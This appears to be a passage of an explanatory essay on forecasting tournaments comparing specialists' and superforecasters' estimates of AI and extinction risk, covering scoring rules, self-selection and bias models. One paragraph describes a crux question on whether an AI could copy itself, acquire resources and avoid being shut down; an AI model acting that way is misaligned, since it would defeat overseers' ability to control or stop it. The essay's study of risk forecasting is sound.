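| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Each of the four results favored the specialists' view of AI by a factor of between two and four. The results are far from independent, since faster progress in general would raise every score at once. Together they are therefore closer in strength to a single result than to the ratio of about 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying them. They also concern how capable AI would become, and someone who was wrong about that could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

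Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology when they forecast the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air that year.

| 2024 | Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of renewable hydrogen, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, millions of tonnes | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

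The specialists' forecast of carbon capture was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' 32 times too high. Specialists expected more change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Superforecasters look complacent about new technology if we consider only the AI questions, and specialists look credulous if we consider only carbon capture. The superforecasters can't simply have assumed that nothing would change, because their carbon capture forecast was also far too high.

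Over all 38 questions, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, averaging 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is about the gap between the middle student in a class of 100 and the student three places from the bottom.

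### Why assuming continuity scores well

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two rules that need no judgment at all. The no-change rule forecasts that a quantity will stay at its current value, and that an event that isn't happening won't happen. The trend rule adds the recent rate of change:

forecast = current value + recent yearly change × number of years

If a city grew from 500,000 to 510,000 people in a year, the no-change rule would give a forecast of 510,000 three years later, and the trend rule would give 540,000. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

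The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't occur, or quantities that change slowly. Both features favor continuity, and so does the way that scoring works. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event really has a 1% chance. The forecaster who says 1% and the one who says 0% can expect average scores of

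saying 1%: 0.01 × (0.01 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0099

saying 0%: 0.01 × (0 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0 − 0)² = 0.0100

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0% has an expected Brier score only 0.0001 worse than one who says 1%. Across 38 independent events of this kind, there is a 68% chance that none happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0% every time gets a perfect score and beats the one who correctly said 1%.

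A good record on short questions is therefore weak evidence about how someone handles rare disasters, and superforecasters' reputation rests on questions that resolve within about two years. If an established trend has a 2% chance of breaking in any year, someone who assumes that it will continue is right 96% of the time over two years, but only 21% of the time over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. A forecaster with years of feedback on short questions would learn to trust continuity, which is correct for those questions, much as Hertwig's students learned from a small sample of clicks that large losses were rare.

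None of this shows that superforecasters are biased about extinction. Trends can break in many ways, and humanity would survive nearly all of them. A superforecaster who knows that trends are less likely to hold over 78 years may already have allowed for this and concluded that the chance of extinction is 1%. That person's resolved forecasts would look the same as those of someone who had never considered the difference.

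Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Neither specialists nor outsiders can therefore claim that the more accurate participants tended to share their level of concern. However, the test could have missed a modest connection, because the participants were all fairly good forecasters and luck had a large effect on scores over so few questions.

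The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. A yes would favor the specialists by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Most of the evidence about who was right comes from surprises, which by definition take longer to arrive.

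### Skeptics and worried specialists in 2023

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute held a smaller and more intensive debate about AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours reading, writing and talking on video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

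This project answered some of the complaints about the tournament, since the participants focused on one subject and could explain each other's arguments well by the end. The two groups still didn't converge. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates said that arguments made during the project were not the reason.

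The groups also searched for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance and said that it would raise their estimate of the danger from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they would have to lower it slightly if no such finding came. Writing x for the estimate in that case,

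0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%, so x ≈ 0.09%

The less concerned group would be ten times as worried after a finding they thought very unlikely, and barely less worried without it. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding. Together, these expected changes would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the groups' median members. Most of the disagreement therefore concerns events that no one expects to observe by 2030.

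Members of both groups could also learn from whether their own peers changed their minds, much as people in the World Trade Center looked to their colleagues. If everyone in a group waits for the others, the group will change its view slowly, whatever the evidence.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Their risk estimates were much closer over the longer period of 1,000 years, with the skeptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a severe fall in population or very low human well-being. Karger took this as a sign that the groups disagreed mainly about timing. The median skeptic thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant thought this would happen in 2045.

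That reading is plausible, but the second question covered a longer period and a wider set of outcomes than the first, and the answers don't show how much each difference contributed. If the skeptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their 0.12%. They may have expected most near-term outcomes to fall short of an existential catastrophe, or the risk to stay low until the technology matured.

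Judging by their answers, the skeptics did not treat an unprecedented disaster as impossible, and many thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. They reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from a different precedent, the many large animals that died out when a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups reasoned from the past, but they disagreed about which precedent was the better guide to the future.

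The skeptics were also more doubtful of theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the report suggested that this may result from their position, since someone who expects continuity can point to the record, while someone who expects a break has to explain how it would happen. As another reader replied, long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, so the skeptics had good reason to be cautious. But the same caution would have led them to doubt a correct argument about an unprecedented event.

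### Experts, superforecasters and the public in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel on the future of AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The experts on the panel include AI scientists, industry leaders and economists. Many of them know the technology well but don't work on catastrophic risk, so they are outsiders to that field.

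One question asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected level of impact, summer 2025 | 7.18 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| Average expected level of impact, spring 2026 | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
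| Median year in which AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as far as experts did in nine months, and they now expect AI to manage the eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts expect. This fits people who assume continuity until the data change and then update on the new data. Their low forecasts of AI progress in 2022 don't seem to have come from a fixed refusal to believe in it.

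Even the updated forecasts may have underestimated AI progress. All three groups forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and their medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a new model that had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Forecasters can correct themselves this way only if they get regular results. AI developers release new systems every few weeks, and forecasters can compare each one with their expectations. Forecasters have no such results for extinction. The published highlights of the 2026 survey include no question about extinction, so they don't show whether superforecasters' 1% estimate has risen along with their expectations for AI. When the institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, most kept their original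 estimates.

The public expected the least change from AI but was the least hopeful about it. Only 42% expected its overall effect on the country to be positive, and 39% thought it would make people worse at difficult decisions. Superforecasters expected far more change and were the most optimistic of the three groups. A group can therefore expect little change without expecting things to go well, and vice versa.

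## Whether outsiders' biases offset the self-selection of worried experts

After four months of argument, specialists and superforecasters still disagreed about the probability of human extinction, with specialists estimating 6% and superforecasters 1%. Planners who need a single estimate can assume the truth lies in between only if the two groups err in opposite directions. That would require that worried people join the field and push its estimates too high, and that outsiders discount disasters without precedent and so estimate too low. Even then, the midpoint is right only if the two errors are equally large.

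### Who joins the field and who joins the study

About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that counts reducing extinction risk among its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader quoted these figures from the full report in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The organizers also found that 44% of specialists and 11% of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk.

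Neither figure measures a bias, but self-selection could create one. Imagine 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 think the chance of extinction is 1% and 1,000 think it is 10%. If one in 1,000 of the first group and one in 50 of the second become specialists, the field will have 9 members who say 1% and 20 who say 10%. The median estimate will then be 10% among specialists and 1% among all 10,000 people, without anyone having learned anything about the risk.

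If the chance in this example really is 10%, self-selection has gathered the people who were already right. Self-selection explains why specialists differ from the population, but it makes them wrong only if the population was closer to the truth.

People also chose whether to take part in the tournament, which may have had the opposite effect. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the specialists most worried about these risks may not have joined because they were too busy trying to reduce them. He was not very concerned about this, because the tournament's estimates resembled those in earlier surveys of experts. Three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions were not worth their time. The superforecasters who did take part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

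According to another comment on the announcement, 51% of specialists then dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The commenter thought a long forecasting tournament was a stranger commitment for specialists than for superforecasters, so the specialists who joined were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments about extinction. Karger doubted that the dropouts affected the final medians much, since the participants who stayed hardly changed their forecasts.

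### An audience that chose to come

The audience for the Harvard talk in March 2026 shows how far a self-selected group can differ from others. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the 89 who completed surveys both before and after the talk.

Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a very similar question, and their median was 5%. If we take the middle of the audience's range, 50%, the audience's odds were 19 times the researchers'.

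Self-selection can't explain all of this difference. The Harvard question asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and had them choose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. AI had also advanced a lot since 2023. The researchers' answers may have been too low, since people who think a technology is very dangerous may decide not to build it. But the audience was also unrepresentative of Harvard. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in 2024.

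Most of these people were outsiders. Only 10 of the 89 described their knowledge of the subject as expert, and half worked outside academia. People who had heard little about the arguments were, on average, about as worried before the talk as those who had heard a great deal. If worry came mainly from studying the arguments, the better-informed people should have been more worried. But self-selection could have hidden this pattern, because newcomers may have come only if they were already worried, while experts may have come from professional interest.

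The event included a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation in which the moderator raised counterarguments, and questions from the audience. The table shows how people's estimates changed.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
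| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers could have learned something the experts already knew, or the speaker could have persuaded the people least able to spot a weak argument. Some may have felt pressure to agree with him. Soares and the moderator, the physicist Greg Kestin, also wrote the study. Whatever the reason for the increase, most of the gap between the audience and AI researchers existed before the talk. The audience's average estimate started about 45 points above the researchers' median and rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

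### Two factors and one gap

We can write the claim that the errors cancel as a simple model. Let the true odds be the odds that a person would give after weighing all the available evidence without bias. Self-selection multiplies the specialists' odds by a factor a, which is above 1, and the outsiders' biases multiply theirs by a factor b, which is below 1:

specialists' odds = a × true odds

outsiders' odds = b × true odds

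In the tournament, the specialists' 6% corresponds to odds of 6/94 and the superforecasters' 1% to odds of 1/99. If we divide one equation by the other, the true odds disappear:

a / b = (6/94) / (1/99) ≈ 6.3

Multiplying the equations and taking the square root gives the geometric mean, the midpoint on a scale of ratios:

√(6/94 × 1/99) = true odds × √(a × b)

The left side is about 0.025, or a probability of 2.5%. This equals the true figure only if a × b = 1, which would mean the specialists' odds were 2.5 times too high and the superforecasters' 2.5 times too low. The tournament gives only the ratio of a to b, so it can't show whether the errors cancel.

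Every row in the table below fits the tournament's medians perfectly.

| Specialists' factor (a) | Superforecasters' factor (b) | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 6.3 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 1.3% |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 2.5% |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 11.3% |

The rows for 1.3% and 4.9% both include some self-selection and some outsider bias, but they differ in whether specialists or superforecasters make most of the error. Being sure that both biases exist is therefore not enough to choose between the rows.

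The top and bottom rows drop the assumption that the two groups err in opposite directions. If the percentage format inflates everybody's estimate of a very rare event, the true risk could be below 1%. If both groups have missed some danger, it could be above 6%. Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris against assuming that the answer must lie between the groups' estimates, because a tournament collects opinions, which could all be too high or all too low.

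Measuring either factor would determine the other. If b were 0.67, which matches the optimism people showed about catching COVID-19, a would be 4.2 and self-selection would account for most of the gap. But nobody has measured b for superforecasters.

### Whether the two biases could cancel

Scope insensitivity and slow evacuation don't belong in the calculation, because they are errors in how people value outcomes and how they act. That leaves b consisting mainly of the habit of judging the future by remembered disasters, along with careless arithmetic over long periods and any optimism about themselves that people extend to humanity.

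Likewise, specialists who joined the field only because extinction would be uniquely bad add nothing to *a*. A survey asking specialists why they entered the field would help, but they may not remember what they believed before they studied it.

The direction of outsiders' bias is also uncertain, since people overestimate some rare dangers. Superforecasters have spent years on short-range questions that rewarded a belief in continuity, which could push their forecasts down. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that people used to forecasting for rewards might lean toward survival, because nobody can collect a prize if the world ends. He also asked whether specialists might be protecting their prestige and reputation, which could push their forecasts up. The prize problem affects the main long-range figures less than it might seem. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that those figures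 came from a question with no payment for accuracy, though habits learned in paid tournaments could still affect superforecasters' answers.

The model also assumes that one pair of factors applies to every danger. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement compared the superforecasters' estimates with those of Toby Ord, the philosopher whose table of risks helped inspire the tournament. The last column of the table below shows Ord's odds divided by the superforecasters'.

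| Danger | Ord, 2021–2120 | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 29 |
| Engineered pathogens | About 3% | 0.01% | About 300 |

Ord thought engineered pathogens about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, a wider category than extinction, over a longer period, but these differences are unlikely to explain the opposite rankings. At least part of the disagreement is therefore about particular dangers. A general correction for worried specialists or complacent outsiders wouldn't remove it, because multiplying every estimate by the same factor can't change their order.

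### Replacing the superforecasters with the public

"Outsiders" can mean superforecasters or the general public, and the midpoint depends heavily on which group is used. The specialists' figure is 6% throughout the table.

| Outsiders | Their median | Specialists' odds divided by theirs | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 6.3 | 2.5% |
| Public, answering in percentages | 5% | 1.2 | 5.5% |
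| Public, answering "1 in X" after seeing rare events | 1 in 15 million | About 960,000 | About 1 in 15,000 |

Based on the public's percentage answers, the two groups' errors would cancel if each group were off by a factor of only about 1.1, in opposite directions. But both groups could be wrong in the same direction, and taking the midpoint would not correct that.

If the midpoint is right for the "1 in X" answers, the specialists' odds are nearly 1,000 times too high and the public's are nearly 1,000 times too low. The highest midpoint is more than 800 times the lowest, although the specialists' estimate is the same in each case. Specialists might also have answered differently in the "1 in X" form, so the gap in that row may reflect the question format as much as a difference between the groups.

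Anyone who says that outsiders' biases offset self-selection therefore has to say which outsiders they mean. Most of the evidence about bias comes from the public, whose two answers in the table are very far apart. Superforecasters' answers may be steadier, but the institute had not tried the "1 in X" form on them as of Karger's 2024 interview, and the studies of flood plains, charity and unrealistic optimism did not test them either.

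### A gap without any bias

Specialists and outsiders could also disagree because each group knows something that the other doesn't. To see how this works, start both groups at the same odds, 0.0202, or a probability of about 2%. The specialists have evidence about new technology that multiplies the odds by 3.16. The superforecasters have independent evidence about how often predictions of disaster fail, which halves them. The specialists will say 6% and the superforecasters 1%, and both will have reasoned perfectly. Someone with all the evidence would multiply the odds by both numbers:

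0.0202 × 3.16 × 0.5 ≈ 0.032

The result is about 3.1%, close to the simple midpoint. But the groups' private evidence could also point the same way. Suppose both groups start at odds of 0.00505, or about 0.5%. The specialists then see evidence that multiplies the odds by 12.6, and the superforecasters see independent evidence that doubles them. The groups will again estimate 6% and 1%, but the combined evidence supports about 11%. This is higher than either estimate because neither group has seen the other's reason for worry.

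Specialists probably have evidence that outsiders lack. They know how a pathogen spreads or a weapon kills, and they have spent more time looking for ways that safeguards could fail. Yudkowsky pointed out that a detailed reassurance can be as misleading as a detailed story of doom. If a danger is controlled by five separate safeguards, each 95% reliable, there is a 23% chance that at least one fails, and any one failure could be fatal. An outsider who finds each safeguard convincing may overlook this.

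Superforecasters have practiced on questions about politics and war, which is relevant because whether a new technology kills everyone depends partly on how governments and armies respond. They also have a better-documented record than specialists on questions with known answers, though this helps less if technology is now changing too fast for ordinary patterns to hold. Their independence from the specialists' community may also matter. Karger described exchanges in which a specialist cited Ord's estimates and a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's beliefs, not evidence. If many specialists start from the same book, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

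If the gap came only from private evidence, four months of discussion should have shrunk it, since the participants could have shared that evidence. The gap on extinction from AI did shrink somewhat. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI specialists' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, which reduced the ratio of their odds from 12.7 to 8.1. He put little weight on this, because many specialists had dropped out and the news may have changed people's minds. Participants also exchanged arguments slowly and often badly, so the remaining gap could still reflect evidence that one side never managed to explain.

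### Yudkowsky's warning

People who argue that specialists selected themselves and people who argue that outsiders are biased are both trying to judge a probability by examining those who state it. Yudkowsky warned against this at the end of his 2008 chapter, although defenders of the specialists draw on his list of biases. He advised readers who suspect an opponent of a psychological error to first show where the opponent's facts are wrong, asking, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?"

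His example was a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilization. A critic could call it a symptom of the author's inability to cope with modern society, and might even be right about the author. But the critic would still need astronomy and a record of past impacts to learn how often asteroids strike the Earth.

Yudkowsky also listed technical errors that people who assess catastrophes should remember. Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard proposed that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to build a weapon. Lord Kelvin calculated in several ways that the Earth had to be less than 40 million years old. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction in lithium-7. An observer might have accused Fermi of complacency or Kelvin of overconfidence, but it took evidence from physics to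 show that they were wrong.

Psychology can still help outsiders who can't follow the technical arguments decide whom to trust. They can reasonably ask whether a specialist would have said 6% whatever the evidence. If so, the specialist's estimate should carry no weight, but that isn't evidence that the risk is low, just as an alarm that sounds every day is no evidence that there isn't a fire. Likewise, if superforecasters would have said 1% in any case, we should disregard their estimate, but that wouldn't raise the probability to 6%.

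Yudkowsky thought that knowing about biases could make people worse at reasoning. He described research by Taber and Lodge in which politically knowledgeable students were better at arguing against evidence they disliked, and so more prone to bias. Someone who learns about self-selection but applies it only to specialists, or about normalcy bias but applies it only to skeptics, gains a way to ignore those people. Yudkowsky asked readers who discount an expert's confidence to discount their own by the same standard.

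He thought research on heuristics and biases was harder to abuse than psychoanalysis, citing the conjunction fallacy. The accuser has to name the details that make a story improbable, and the accused can defend them. Someone accused of normalcy bias or self-selection has much less to respond to. A specialist can't prove that they would have changed careers if the evidence had been weaker, and a superforecaster can't prove that they would have been alarmed if it had been stronger.

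### Observations that could separate the factors

Researchers could estimate the effect of self-selection by asking students how likely they think extinction is before they choose careers, then asking them again years later. If the students who became specialists gave high estimates from the start, the field attracts people who are already worried. If their estimates were ordinary at first and rose as they worked, either the evidence or their worried colleagues changed their minds.

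The commenter who wrote about openness suggested recruiting academics and doctoral students from unrelated fields to make forecasts, but expected that only unusually open people would agree. Researchers could get around this by recruiting volunteers for a long project and randomly assigning some to study extinction and the others to study something else. Because participants wouldn't choose their topic, any difference in their later estimates of extinction would come from what they studied. The commenter also proposed giving every participant a personality test. Specialists who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency toward worry, might be expressing a general sense that the world is dangerous.

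The size of the outsiders' bias is easier to measure for familiar dangers. Karger tried this informally with Luisa Rodriguez, who guessed that an American had less than a one in a million chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. After he told her that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. He thought the answer was about 1 in 50,000, which would make her first guess at least 20 times too low. One person's guess is only an illustration, but asking many specialists and superforecasters the same questions would show whether either group misjudges small probabilities in general.

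A larger test would use events that have not happened yet. If the median specialist gives an event a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gives it 1%, its not happening favors the superforecasters by only about 1.05 to 1. It would take 45 independent questions like this, with none of the events happening, to favor them by 10 to 1. If the specialists were right, we would expect two or three of the 45 events to happen.

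With enough questions, the researchers could also measure each factor separately, because the share of events that happened would approximate the true probability. If 30 events out of 1,000 happened, the true probability would be about 3%. The specialists' odds would then be about 2.1 times what they should be, and the superforecasters' odds about a third. The rows of the table would no longer all fit equally well.

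A test needs events on which the two groups disagree and that will either happen or not within a few years. Such events are hard to find. Karger reported that people who disagreed strongly about long-term risks gave surprisingly similar short-term forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute found little difference in accuracy between the two groups.

Correcting outsiders' estimates would also require evidence that a factor measured on ordinary events applies to extinction. Karger suggested approaching the problem in steps. Researchers could first ask for the chance that lightning kills someone this year, then the chance 50 years from now, when the old record will be less relevant, and then move to questions with less and less history behind them. If a group's estimates stayed too low by about the same factor throughout, there would be some reason to expect that factor to apply to an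 event with no record. If the factor grew or changed direction, a correction based on familiar dangers could make the estimate of extinction worse.
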